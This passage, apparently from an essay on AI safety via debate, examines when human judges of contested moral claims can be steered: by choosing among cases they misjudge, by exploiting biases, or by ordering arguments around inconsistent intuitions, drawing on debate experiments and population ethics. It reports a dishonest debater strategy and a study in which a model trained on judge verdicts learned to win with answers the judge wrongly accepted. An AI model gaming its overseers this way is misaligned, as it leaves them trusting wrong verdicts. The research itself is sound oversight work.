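Developers can find the induced distribution by recording which questions the trained debaters put to the judge, but they can't learn from this how often she answers correctly. A reader of Irving's post asked how anyone could measure ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known answers to compare with hers. The reply was that teams with more time and expertise can sometimes give more accurate answers, which would partly check hers. This should work for a disputed point in surgery, but it works for the surgeon case only if more time and expertise bring people closer to the truth about right and wrong. Philosophers who have spent decades on such cases still disagree.

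### One wrong verdict among many cases

Suppose Alice is defending a false claim and has a pool of cases to choose from. The judge would give the wrong verdict on 5% of them, and her errors are independent, so that a mistake about one case makes a mistake about another neither more nor less likely. Suppose also that any wrong verdict would be usable, meaning that it would win the debate for Alice. She needs only one. With k cases in the pool, the chance that there is at least one is

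1 − 0.95<sup>k</sup>.

The second column of the table gives the result. The third also includes the effect of Bob's part, described later, assuming he can expose nine out of ten wrong verdicts. This leaves 0.5% of cases in which the judge's verdict is wrong and stays wrong.

| Cases in the pool | Chance of a usable wrong verdict | Chance if Bob can expose 90% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% |
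| 5 | 23% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 64% | 9.5% |
| 50 | 92% | 22% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 39% |

Without Bob, 14 cases are enough to make the chance better than even. The 5% is an illustration, since nobody has measured the real figure. Some wrong verdicts would be of no use to Alice, but if only half helped her, the chance with 100 cases would still be 92%.

Alice can win through a judge's mistake without knowing that it is one. If her main claim is false and the rest of her argument is sound, any verdict that completes the argument must be wrong, so she only has to predict what the judge will say. Training can lead her to such cases because it rewards whatever won. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers trained a model on math problems with known answers, using a judge's verdicts as the reward and no opponent. The model's reward kept rising, but its accuracy soon peaked and then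 fell as it got better at finding answers that the judge wrongly accepted.

Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, makes a similar point about philosophy as a whole. The theory of knowledge has accumulated scores of thought experiments, and philosophers can test a theory against any of them. Even if each verdict is probably right, it would be very rash to assume that all of them are. A community that permanently abandons a theory at the first contrary verdict is therefore in serious danger of abandoning a true one. Williamson calls such a method "error-fragile", a term he takes from Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg.

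Scientists guard against mistaken observations by rarely letting a single one refute a theory. They may set it aside as an anomaly and wait to see whether a better theory explains it. Philosophers generally accept a verdict only if most of those whose work it affects are themselves persuaded. A recursive debate with one judge has neither safeguard. A panel of judges would provide something like the second, but it would catch only errors peculiar to one person. Williamson worries more about heuristics that nearly everyone uses, which produce the same wrong verdict each time someone repeats the thought experiment.

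Shared heuristics also mean that errors are not independent. Suppose the 100 cases fall into 20 groups of five similar ones, and the judge gets each group entirely right or entirely wrong. The chance that Alice has a usable case drops from 99.4% to 64%. But any usable case now comes with four others like it, and the five appear to confirm each other. When Bob asks the judge to compare the case with a similar one, the judge makes the same mistake again.

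### What the opponent has to show

To cancel Alice's advantage, Bob must recognise that a verdict is wrong and convince the judge of this in the rounds that remain. He has to be able to do it for whichever case Alice picks. With 100 cases in the pool, he would need to expose about 99% of the wrong verdicts to bring her chance below 5%. If Alice learns which errors he can expose, she will avoid those cases, and all that matters then is whether there are any he can't. (Irving proposes a rule that would let Bob overrule a small share of the judge's answers without proving them wrong.)

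When the judge misreads a card, Bob can ask her to look again or have someone else read it, and the second reading does not rely on the first. Gold can be checked in a similar way. Williamson (2023), in *Heuristics*, compares misleading counterexamples to fool's gold, and points out that anyone who doubts a lump of gold can have it tested at an assay office. There is no equivalent test for a supposed counterexample. Looking harder at the case may not help, because people may check a verdict with the same faulty heuristic they used to reach it. Philosophers have also been going over many of the standard cases for decades, so Williamson doubts that resolving to be more careful would make much difference.

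One of his examples of a misleading heuristic concerns the puzzle of the heap, a good test of recursive debate. Alice claims that a single grain of sand is a heap. She starts with 10,000 grains, which everyone agrees is a heap, and says at each step that if this pile is a heap, it will still be one with one grain fewer. Bob has to challenge one of her 9,999 steps. Whichever he picks, the judge compares two piles that look exactly alike and sides with Alice. If there is a smallest heap, only one step is false, so the judge would be right about 9,998 of them and still uphold an absurd conclusion. The judge would at least know that something had gone wrong, because nobody believes that one grain is a heap. The judge would have no such warning in the surgeon debate, because its main claim is disputed.

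Bob could instead try to explain the judge's intuition. According to Williamson's *Heuristics in philosophy*, identifying the heuristics we rely on may help us work out where they make us most vulnerable to error. To use this in a debate, Bob has to show that the judge's verdict comes from a particular heuristic, that the heuristic fails in certain kinds of cases, and that this is one of them. In the heap puzzle, he can show that the heuristic fails by following the steps to the end. In the surgeon case, he can trace the intuition to the harm that killing patients does in real hospitals. But to show that it misleads the judge here, he would have to show that operating is right, which is what the debate is about.

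Instructing the judge to be more receptive to explanations like Bob's would not help, because a dishonest debater can offer them too, and a judge who easily gives up her intuitions will give up some correct ones.

An opponent clearly helps when errors are checkable. In the mathematics experiments, accuracy rose higher with debate than without it, then levelled off instead of falling. Another experiment trained a model with a weaker judge. When the first debater could reply to objections, this model was nearly as accurate as one trained with the standard judge and no replies, although the weaker judge's own verdicts were less reliable. But the judge can verify a mathematical objection, whereas Bob's objection to claim 2 may only give her another intuition to consider.

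### Experiments on rhetoric and bias

Researchers have begun to measure how biases and prior beliefs affect the people who judge debates. The three most relevant studies, all from 2026, use questions with known answers because the verdicts could not be scored otherwise.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment using four detective stories. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each model gave three speeches and could interpret the evidence in its own way but not add to it. Liu and colleagues then made versions in which one side's speeches played on a known bias, such as the tendency to trust technical language. That side accused the culprit in half of these versions and the innocent suspect in the other half. This produced 68 debates. Each of the 369 participants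 read one debate and said who was guilty, with a small bonus for a correct answer.

The manipulation shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four biases tested ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, though none was statistically significant on its own. The 8.6 points are half the difference between debates in which one side used the manipulation and debates in which the other did. The full difference is about 17 points, so at least 17 judges in 100 would have accused a different person if the other side had used it.

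Liu and colleagues also selected their debates, keeping a manipulated one only if it moved at least one of six language models towards the manipulated side and none away from it. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of debates that had already swayed at least one model, rather than of such rhetoric in general. A debater that learned from the human judges' own verdicts could select much more precisely for what sways them. But Liu and colleagues told their models to use this rhetoric, and did not study whether debaters would learn to use it in training.

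This experiment would also work for intuitions, because measuring the shift does not require knowing who committed the crime. A developer could have debaters present the surgeon case in different styles and see whether the verdict on claim 2 changes with the style. As with the order of the stories, a shift would show that something irrelevant was affecting the verdicts, but not which verdicts were right.

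Accuracy is different because Liu and colleagues had to know the culprit to measure it. Judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first, but only 41% when the accuser spoke second. However, the culprit's accuser always spoke first in two stories and always second in the other two, so part of the gap may be due to the stories with the accuser first being easier.

Many participants also explained their verdicts, and those who relied on physical evidence, rather than on things like motive or opportunity, were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This correlation may arise because careful readers are more likely both to mention physical evidence and to be right. Liu and colleagues suggest testing whether it helps to direct judges' attention to such evidence. It probably would in a detective story, but claim 2 has no comparable evidence. Both debaters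 accept the stipulated physical facts of the case, which don't settle whether operating is wrong.

Noticing the manipulation may offer some protection. The 88 participants who correctly identified which side had used it chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. But participants identified the side after giving their verdict, and people may be more willing to call a side biased once they have decided against it. So the result doesn't establish that Bob could protect a judge by pointing out what Alice is doing.

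### Experiments on prior beliefs

Judges usually come to a debate with opinions, and the debate may have to change them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether it can in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a paper accepted at NeurIPS. They wrote ten questions on each of ten little-known scientific and technological topics, and each question had one true answer and one plausible false one. One question was whether the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment, had set a record for sustained fusion energy or had never sustained a fusion reaction. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing answers. The five experiments had 507 human participants, about half of whom started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

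In the main debate experiment, 41.3% of people had the right answer before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. In a comparison experiment, people questioned a single model that argued for one assigned answer, and their accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Accuracy before the debate was below chance, so it would have risen to about 50% even if debate had only confused people into answering at random. That could account for up to 8.7 of the 16.3 points gained. Random answering is probably not the whole explanation, because Carro and colleagues report that debate corrected far more beliefs than it reversed.

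Accuracy rose further, from 45.8% to 65.3%, when Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and weighted their votes by confidence. Letting people discuss the debate with each other added nothing. Confident judges were also more often right. Only 28% of judgements were made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, but 75% of those were correct. A developer could therefore ignore hesitant verdicts on factual questions. But nobody can check in the same way whether confident moral intuitions are more often correct, and act utilitarians and their critics can be equally confident.

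Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% when it was assigned no beliefs in advance, but Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it has to change a belief they already hold. The stronger models probably knew many of the facts from training, so they had less to learn from the debate.

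If that is right, the human improvement is a poor guide to what would happen at claim 2. Someone who has never heard of the Joint European Torus can learn from the debaters what it achieved. But when the surgeon debate reaches its leaf, the judge already has all the facts of the case, so further argument would have to change how the case strikes her. Debate might still help earlier, for instance by correcting a judge who thinks the five patients could survive without the operation.

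Carro and colleagues also assigned the debaters the statements to defend, so, as the researchers acknowledge, their results concern average-case rather than worst-case robustness. In Irving's terms, they measured accuracy on questions written by researchers, not on an induced distribution. A debater who could search a large pool for a question this judge would get wrong could do much better than the dishonest debaters in the experiment.

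The stated reason for using factual questions is that subjects on which people hold strong beliefs, such as divisive political issues, often have no agreed answer to score against. An experiment on such subjects could still show that a debate changes people's minds, but not that it improves their judgement.

### When research makes judges more confident

In *Confirmation Bias*, a 2026 AAAI conference paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues studied a different situation, in which judges see an AI system's own answer and know that it is usually right. Over several weeks, the 106 participants in the main study each answered 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw an answer written by GPT-4, now an old model, and then researched the question online. Half of them also received questions from GPT-4 to guide their research.

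The guidance did not help overall. In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them, even when those answers were wrong. In law or surgery, a developer can detect this misplaced confidence by comparing the final judgements with the correct answers. If a judge read more about the surgeon case and became surer that operating is wrong, a developer could not tell whether she had understood the case better or had only found more support for her existing view.

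A preliminary experiment with 192 people tested something closer to debate. An older model, GPT-3.5, answered about 75% of the questions correctly on its own. People who could talk to it before answering were right 69% of the time. Those who first read a short argument the model had written for each side were right 73% of the time, no better than if they had accepted the model's answers.

In a longer version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) add that reading both arguments did make people more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong. This finding was exploratory, as they had not planned the test in advance. The arguments made people less inclined to adopt the model's answer, but the researchers found no significant evidence that this depended on whether the answer was right. People may therefore have become generally more sceptical without becoming better at recognising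 errors. Those who read the arguments also gave less accurate probabilities overall than those who had not.

Recchia and colleagues looked at 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer although the model had originally got the question wrong. In 40 of them, the person had got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways, or both. A judge could also look for contradictions in the surgeon debate, but they would expose a careless debater more reliably than a mistaken intuition, because Alice and Bob can each defend a consistent position.

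The experiments did not include debates with several rounds, and Recchia and colleagues say their negative results provide little evidence about oversight methods in general. They also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model did better than the people or the model alone. They suggest that, on factual questions, part of the improvement may have come from people answering what they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. If the judge did the same at claim 2, the model would supply the intuition that the judge was there to provide.

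### Debaters who adapt to the judge

Unlike studies that use questions with known answers, an earlier study by Carro and other researchers, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), used subjective questions. It gave the judge a persona, such as a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice. The models tended to prefer defending the position that suited the judge's persona over the one that matched their own prior beliefs. When the debaters spoke in turn, the second had an advantage. In the detective debates, by contrast, judges favoured the manipulated side more when it spoke first.

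Because the questions had no agreed answers, the study measured how persuasive the debaters were, not how accurate the verdicts were. The models also chose a position rather than a case. Their preference still matters for the calculation about the pool of cases, which assumes that Alice picks whatever this judge is likely to accept. A model that considers the judge's character when choosing its side could presumably do the same when choosing its examples.

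## When convincing intuitions contradict one another

A debater who can choose which case the judge considers may find one that she gets wrong. The choice can also decide the debate when the judge would confidently defend all her intuitions, because claims that are each convincing may not all be true together. She can then give opposite answers to the same question, depending on which case she is shown, without changing her mind about anything.

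### The mere addition paradox

Population ethics compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit showed that a few principles about such outcomes, each hard to deny, lead to a conclusion that most philosophers refuse to accept. Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) gives a short version of the argument. Huemer assigns numbers to how well people's lives go, where a life above 0 is worth living and a life below 0 is worse than none. He compares three worlds by well-being alone, setting aside values such as justice and knowledge.

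| World | Who lives there | Total well-being | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at level 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | The same 1 million people at level 101, and 99 million others at level 1 | 200 million | 2 |
| Z | The same 100 million people as in A+, all at level 3 | 300 million | 3 |

The argument has three premises:

1. **Benign addition.** Making everyone in a world better off, and adding people whose lives are worth living, results in a better world.
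2. **Non-anti-egalitarianism.** If two worlds have the same population, and one has a higher total, a higher average and a more equal distribution of well-being, that one is better.
3. **Transitivity.** If x is better than y, and y is better than z, then x is better than z.

Benign addition implies that A+ is better than A, and non-anti-egalitarianism implies that Z is better than A+. By transitivity, Z is better than A. The same argument works with other numbers, so for any happy population, however large, there is a better world with a large enough population whose lives are all barely worth living. Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion.

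In Parfit's original version, the extra people make no difference to those already there, hence "mere addition". Huemer makes the first million slightly happier as well, so A+ is better even counting only the people who exist in both worlds. The extra people would presumably also choose a life at level 1 over no life. Non-anti-egalitarianism could be false only if equality made a world worse, which hardly anyone believes. Someone with intransitive preferences, who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, would pay a little for each swap and end up with what they started with but less money.

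Opponents of the conclusion most often reject benign addition. A few, including Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, reject transitivity, though both admit it is very intuitive. Huemer accepts the conclusion.

### Two debates before the same judge

Suppose a judge finds all three premises convincing and also finds it obvious that Z is not better than A. Alice argues that Z is better, and Bob argues that it isn't.

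In one debate, Alice presents the three premises and Bob challenges benign addition. The judge considers the move from A to A+, in which everyone in A gains and the newcomers are glad to be alive. She accepts the premise, so Alice wins and the conclusion stands. Bob would still have lost if he had challenged another premise, because the judge accepts those too.

In another debate, Bob argues that Z is not better than A, because everyone in A has an excellent life and nobody in Z has more than a barely worthwhile one. Alice challenges the comparison. The judge pictures the two worlds and agrees with Bob, so Bob wins and the claim that Z is better is rejected.

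The judge has not misread anything, and she would give the same answers next week. In the notation used earlier, the human oracle H is the same function in both debates, and only the leaf claim differs.

Under Barnes and Christiano's rules, this can happen within a single debate. If Alice challenges Bob's objection to benign addition and Bob challenges her objection to the direct comparison, only one objection becomes the subject of the next round, and the debater who picks it wins. Barnes and Christiano's team could let the dishonest debater choose because they knew which one that was. Here nobody knows, so a developer who had to give one debater the choice would also be deciding who wins.

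The surgeon debate could go the same way. A judge may be certain that the surgeon must not operate and also find it undeniable that an act can't be wrong if it makes people's lives go better overall than any alternative would. The winner then depends on which claim the debate ends with, since the judge would side with Alice about the surgeon and with Bob about the principle.

### Why the full tree has no single answer

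Irving and colleagues treat a single path chosen by strong debaters as evidence of what the whole tree would show, much as one game of Go between strong players is evidence about the opening move. This works for Go because the rules give every finished position one score. The claim "Z is better than A", however, has two values. Call it c, and call the premises p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and p<sub>3</sub>. If c rests on the premises, its value is

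H(p<sub>1</sub>) ∧ H(p<sub>2</sub>) ∧ H(p<sub>3</sub>) = 1,

but if c is itself a leaf, its value is

H(c) = 0.

A tree that contains only one of these breakdowns has a definite answer, and debate can recover it. But UK AISI describes a full tree that might cover every possible breakdown of a claim. That tree would include both, so it needs a rule for cases where they disagree. If one supporting breakdown is enough to establish a claim, then "Z is better than A" and "Z is not better than A" both count as true. If every breakdown has to support the claim, neither counts as true. A developer could add a tie-breaking rule, but that rule would then determine the answer instead of the judge's intuitions.

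This does not refute the theorems about debate, because optimal play still has a definite result under any fixed set of rules. But if the rules let Alice choose the line of argument, she can win with either answer, so her winning is not evidence about the worlds.

*A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List 2002) proves a theorem that shows exactly when such reversals are possible. List imagines someone who considers a series of claims one at a time, with a fixed disposition to accept or reject each claim if it came up alone. They follow that disposition unless their earlier decisions logically settle the claim, in which case they stick to what those decisions imply.

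In one of his examples, a person is disposed to accept that young people should be free to choose their own plans after school, and that if so, compulsory national service is unjustifiable. They are also disposed to accept that national service reduces crime among the young, and that if so, it is justifiable. They end up rejecting national service if they consider freedom first, and supporting it if they consider crime first.

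List proves that a person can accept a claim when considering claims in one order and reject it in another if and only if their dispositions are inconsistent about it, meaning that some of the claims they would accept imply it and others imply its negation. The judge in the population debate meets this condition. If she considers the three premises first, they commit her to the conclusion. If she starts by rejecting the conclusion, she must reject whichever premise comes last. List points out that whoever sets the order can steer the result without changing any of the person's views. A developer who treated verdicts from earlier debates as binding precedents would be following List's procedure.

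Such inconsistencies are hard to find. Asking a question both ways exposes a model that always answers "no", but it would not reveal this inconsistency, because the judge never accepts both a claim and its negation. Any three of her four views could be true together, so someone would have to consider all four to find the contradiction. A developer with 100 accepted claims would have 3,921,225 sets of four to check.

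Unlike the surgeon case, though, a contradiction can prove error without an answer key. Once it is found, at least one of the judge's four views must be false, but the contradiction does not show which one.

### Impossibility theorems

One might hope that the trouble lies in some peculiarity of Parfit's example. If so, a judge could follow Huemer, accept that Z is better, and have consistent views from then on. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, gives a reason to doubt this. He proves that no way of ranking populations from better to worse satisfies five conditions, none of which rules out the Repugnant Conclusion:

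| Condition | Roughly what it requires |
|---|---|
| Egalitarian dominance | A perfectly equal population is better than another of the same size if everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other |
| General non-extreme priority | A slight gain for one person does not outweigh the difference, for enough other people, between an excellent life and one barely worth living |
| Non-elitism | Making one of the best-off people slightly worse off is no loss overall if it brings enough worse-off people up to the same level |
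| Weak non-sadism | For some number of sufficiently bad lives, adding them is never better than adding people whose lives are worth living |
| Weak quality addition | Whatever population already exists, adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living |

The conditions require very little. Non-elitism, for instance, requires only that *some* number of worse-off people be enough, and that number could be in the billions. Part of the proof repeats small trades, each acceptable under the conditions, until they add up to a large one.

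Huemer's position conflicts with weak quality addition. He takes his argument to support the principle that a world is better whenever its total well-being is greater. World A has a total of 100 million. A world with a million people in torment at level −100 and 201 million people at level 1 has a total of 101 million, so it is better than A according to the principle. Arrhenius calls this kind of result the Very Repugnant Conclusion. He points out that someone could accept the original conclusion but reject this one because they give more weight to suffering than to happiness. A judge who had accepted Z might do that and still accept the other conditions. By List's theorem, debaters could then lead her to opposite answers along different paths.

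Arrhenius has proved a series of such theorems, and Thomas's *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* gives shorter proofs and corrects an apparent problem in one of them. Some philosophers reject one of the assumptions, that a finite number of slight losses could turn an excellent life into a terrible one. On their view, either the proofs fail or some of the conditions lose their appeal. Still, the theorems show that the conflict remains after decades of replacing the premises with weaker and more plausible ones, so a developer can't expect more careful wording of the leaf claims to remove it. The theorems concern population ethics, and they don't show that people's intuitions about knowledge or consciousness are inconsistent.

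### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers who find that their convictions conflict usually adjust their principles and verdicts to fit each other, rather than letting one conviction decide. This is the method of reflective equilibrium, which Cummins criticised. Nelson Goodman described it for rules of inference. We justify the rules by the inferences we accept, but we also reject inferences that break rules we are unwilling to give up. John Rawls named the method and used it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and Norman Daniels developed it further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

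Reflective equilibrium starts from what Rawls calls considered judgements, which people make when they are reasonably well informed, are not scared or upset, and have nothing to gain from the answer. Developers could choose judges by the same standard. In a "wide" equilibrium, people also consider rival principles, the arguments for them, and background theories from fields such as psychology. Daniels adds that a background theory should have some support besides the moral judgement it is meant to back up, since otherwise it adds nothing.

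Rawls treats even the firmest convictions as only "provisional fixed points", but in recursive debate a leaf claim stays fixed for the rest of the debate once the judge has decided it. The judge's answer is also what List calls an initial disposition, the verdict someone gives on a claim considered in isolation. Reflective equilibrium starts with such verdicts and allows any of them to change.

Under this method, the judge would consider all four claims in the paradox together. She might keep the premises and accept that Z is better, or keep her verdict on Z and give up benign addition. Either change would remove this contradiction. By List's theorem, debaters could then no longer get opposite answers about Z from her by changing the path.

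But the method may not determine which change she makes. Rawls acknowledged that even one person may have no unique equilibrium, and that the course of the reflection can affect where it ends. If two developers took the same judge through the same arguments in different orders, she could reach consistent beliefs each time but support opposite sides. The choice of order would still have decided the debate, only earlier and less visibly. Defenders of the method reply that it can justify a belief without guaranteeing its truth, and that two incompatible views may be equally justified. That may be reasonable for people's beliefs, but the developer still has to choose one answer.

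Wide reflective equilibrium also takes a lot of work. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes its pure form as "an impossibly demanding method", because it draws in an ever-growing range of principles, arguments and theories. Recursive debate is attractive because the judge has to inspect so little, and a judge who had to examine everything connected to the leaf claim would lose most of that advantage.

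### Putting the contradiction to the judge

A defender of debate can reply that the debaters can tell the judge about the contradiction. When the dispute reaches the direct comparison of Z with A, Alice can point out that the judge accepts three premises that imply the opposite of the answer the judge is about to give. When it reaches benign addition, Bob can show the judge that this premise, together with the other two, implies a conclusion she rejects. Either way, the judge then has to consider which of the four claims is false.

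Showing the judge the contradiction helps if she has a settled view about which claim she would give up first. Suppose it is benign addition. Once she has seen the contradiction, she decides for Bob in both debates, so the path no longer affects the outcome. Whoever is about to lose at the leaf also has good reason to raise the contradiction, since doing so cannot hurt their chances.

However, the new question is at least as contested as the old one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* lists eight ways of dealing with the problem, including giving up transitivity, accepting the conclusion, and accepting that no satisfactory theory exists.

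Huemer offers five tests for deciding whether to revise an intuition. They ask whether:

- it conflicts with other firm and widely shared intuitions;
- a plausible bias or mistake would explain it;
- several independent arguments count against it;
- it lacks both support from other intuitions and a theory that would explain why it is true;
- the contrary view has a natural theoretical explanation.

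Huemer thinks the intuition against Z fails on every count. For example, we may prefer A because we imagine living in one of the two worlds, and would rather be ecstatic than barely content. We also can't picture very large numbers. He illustrates this with a joke about a man who panics when an astronomer says the sun will burn out in five billion years, and calms down when he realises she didn't say five million.

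Alice could use all of this, but the first test is weaker than it looks because every claim in the set conflicts with three firm and widely shared intuitions. Benign addition, for example, conflicts with the other two premises and the verdict on Z. Alice therefore has to rely on the remaining tests. Bob can reply, as Huemer grants, that it is sometimes reasonable to reject a conclusion without identifying the faulty premise. We can know that things move without being able to find the flaw in Zeno's arguments that they don't. The judge then has to rely on intuition to decide whether her certainty about Z is like her certainty about motion.

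Her answer may also depend on how she reached the question. A judge who has spent three rounds on the benefits of A+ may be more willing to give up her verdict on Z than one who has been picturing life in Z. If so, the choice of path matters again, though perhaps less than before.

Evidence that debate makes people revise their beliefs is only somewhat reassuring. Carro and colleagues found that people who were less confident to begin with benefited more, but the paradox exists because people are confident of all four claims. The researchers also tested whether the benefit carried over to related subtopics. Accuracy there rose from 50.56% to 58.43%, but the p-value was 1.0, so the result gives no statistical reason to think that correcting one belief leads people to correct related ones. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment with a moral paradox.

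Resolving one contradiction can expose another. If the judge gives up her verdict on Z because she now accepts the principle of comparing totals, Bob can present her with the million people in torment. If she then restricts the principle, Alice can look for a conflict between the restriction and her other beliefs. A depth limit will eventually stop this, but the judge's views may still be inconsistent.

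### Cross-examination and shifting definitions

Recursive debate already has a way to expose inconsistency. Barnes and colleagues introduced it because dishonest debaters kept changing what they meant. Suppose a debater argues that X is true and implies Y, so Y is true. If X is true in one sense and implies Y in another, the debater can switch between the two senses depending on which step the opponent attacks.

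This happened in a debate about an iceberg with air trapped inside it. The dishonest debater said that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the edge of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only what remains after the air escapes, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. If it includes the air, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase.

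In cross-examination, a debater questions a copy of the opponent taken immediately after the opponent made the disputed statement. The copy doesn't know which step later came under attack, so it can't adapt its answer. The questioner may ask about ten times and show the judge whichever answer is most useful. If the opponent answers consistently, it is committed to one meaning and the questioner can attack the step that fails on that meaning; otherwise, the judge can see that its answers contradict one another.

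The phrase "barely worth living" allows the same trick. Bob might win the direct comparison by describing life in Z as misery with brief moments of relief. Alice can ask an earlier copy of him whether people in Z have reason to be glad they are alive. If the copy says yes, the judge should picture modestly good lives. If it says no, Bob is describing a world other than Z, where lives are at level 3, above 0. Alice could cheat in the other direction when she defends benign addition by making the newcomers in A+ sound contented, and Bob could catch her the same way.

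Some judges may find that the paradox disappears once they picture the right kind of life. For others, it remains even when every term has a fixed meaning. Alice accepts the three premises and the conclusion, while Bob rejects benign addition and the conclusion. Each debater's position is consistent, and their earlier copies would give the same answers. The judge holds the inconsistent views, but the rules don't let anyone cross-examine her.

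A developer using a model as the judge could easily ask separate copies about each of the four claims and compare the answers. This would reveal the contradiction, but not which answer to correct. The mathematical benefits of cross-examination don't help either. In theory, it extends debate from the problems in PSPACE to those in NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and is thought to be larger. But the proof takes the judge's answers as given, so debate would recover the result of a larger computation that relies on the same inconsistent answers.

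### Panels of judges

A developer can't reliably solve the problem by appointing several judges who each hold a consistent view, because their majority verdicts can still contradict one another. List and Pettit (2002) illustrate this in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* with a court of three judges. The defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract (P) and the defendant broke it (Q). One judge accepts only P, another accepts only Q, and the third accepts both. P and Q each have a majority of two to one, but "P and Q" loses by two to one. The court finds the defendant liable if it votes on the premises and not liable if it votes on the conclusion. This is known as the discursive dilemma.

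The mere addition paradox can produce an even sharper conflict. Suppose three judges all deny that Z is better than A, but each blames a different premise:

| | Benign addition | Non-anti-egalitarianism | Transitivity | Z is better than A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

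Whichever premise Bob challenges, the panel supports Alice by two votes to one. If the leaf is the conclusion, the panel supports Bob unanimously. A developer who saw only the vote on a premise would not know that every panel member rejects the conclusion that the vote established.

The judges also have a reason to vote dishonestly. If the debate ends at benign addition, Judge 2 can see that an honest "yes" will establish a conclusion she considers false. She can prevent this by joining Judge 1 in voting "no". List identifies dishonest voting as another way to manipulate path-dependent decisions, alongside control over the order.

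Replacing majority voting with a different rule does not solve the problem in general. List and Pettit prove that no rule can treat all judges equally, decide each claim in the same way using only the votes on that claim, and always produce a complete and consistent set of verdicts when each judge is consistent. Letting one judge decide every claim avoids the problem, but only if that judge's views are consistent.

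A panel is safe when its members agree closely enough. If a share *a* of the judges accepts each of *k* premises, then at most *k*(1 − *a*) of them reject at least one. A majority therefore accepts all the premises together whenever

*a* > 1 − 1/(2*k*).

To guarantee that a majority accepts all the premises, more than 75% of people must accept each of two premises, about 83% each of three, or 95% each of ten. Even the widely shared verdict on Gettier's case would reach the three-premise threshold in only some countries.

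## How an uncertain verdict affects the main question

Those thresholds treat every answer as a yes or no. But a judge can accept each of several premises without being sure of it, and her doubts add up.

### Five premises at 0.8

Suppose Alice's argument needs five premises. The judge thinks each is 80% likely to be true, and that the truth of one has no bearing on the others. The probability that all five are true is

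0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.33.

Bob can challenge only one premise. Whichever he picks, the judge thinks it far more likely to be true than false, so she rules for Alice, even though by her own estimates Alice's argument has a two in three chance of containing a false premise. Unlike the discursive dilemma, this can happen with a single judge whose views are consistent. With 20 premises, each would have to be about 97% likely for the whole argument to be more likely than not to be sound.

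In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe this difficulty in debates about physics puzzles. Two of their honest arguments had around 30 claims each, even with less than half of the tree written out. The two debaters' probabilities for any final claim differed by at most about four percentage points (100% against 96%). The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

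Their remedy is to have debaters state probabilities and to score them. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the debater with the better guess wins, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Under a logarithmic score, the dishonest debater scores about 0.02 higher than the honest one when the claim is true and about 5.3 lower when it is false, so exaggerating loses on average. But scoring the debaters requires finding out whether the claim is true. For claim 2, that it is wrong for the surgeon to operate, the only result available is the judge's answer, so the rule rewards debaters for predicting that answer.

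### A judge who says yes with probability p

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) model the human oracle as stochastic: it answers yes to a given question with some probability p, independently each time. For a contested claim, the natural reading is that each answer comes from a person picked at random, and p is the share of people who would say yes. Asking one person repeatedly would not work, because someone with a settled view gives the same answer every time.

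A developer can estimate which side the majority is on by taking a sample. According to Hoeffding's bound, a standard result in probability, the chance that most of n answers fall on the minority's side is at most

exp(−2n(p − ½)²).

Setting this to 5% gives n ≈ 1.5/(p − ½)².

| Share who say yes | Answers needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 38 |
| 0.55 | 600 |
| 0.51 | 15,000 |

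The bound is higher than necessary, since three answers are enough at 0.9 and about 270 at 0.55. But the number needed still quadruples each time the majority's margin halves. Philosophers who took a side on the teletransporter split about 53 to 47. For that split, the bound requires nearly 1,700 answers, almost the number of respondents in the whole PhilPapers Survey.

This sampling measures the majority view, which may be wrong. If 55% of people are wrong about the surgeon, 600 answers will make a developer confident of the wrong verdict.

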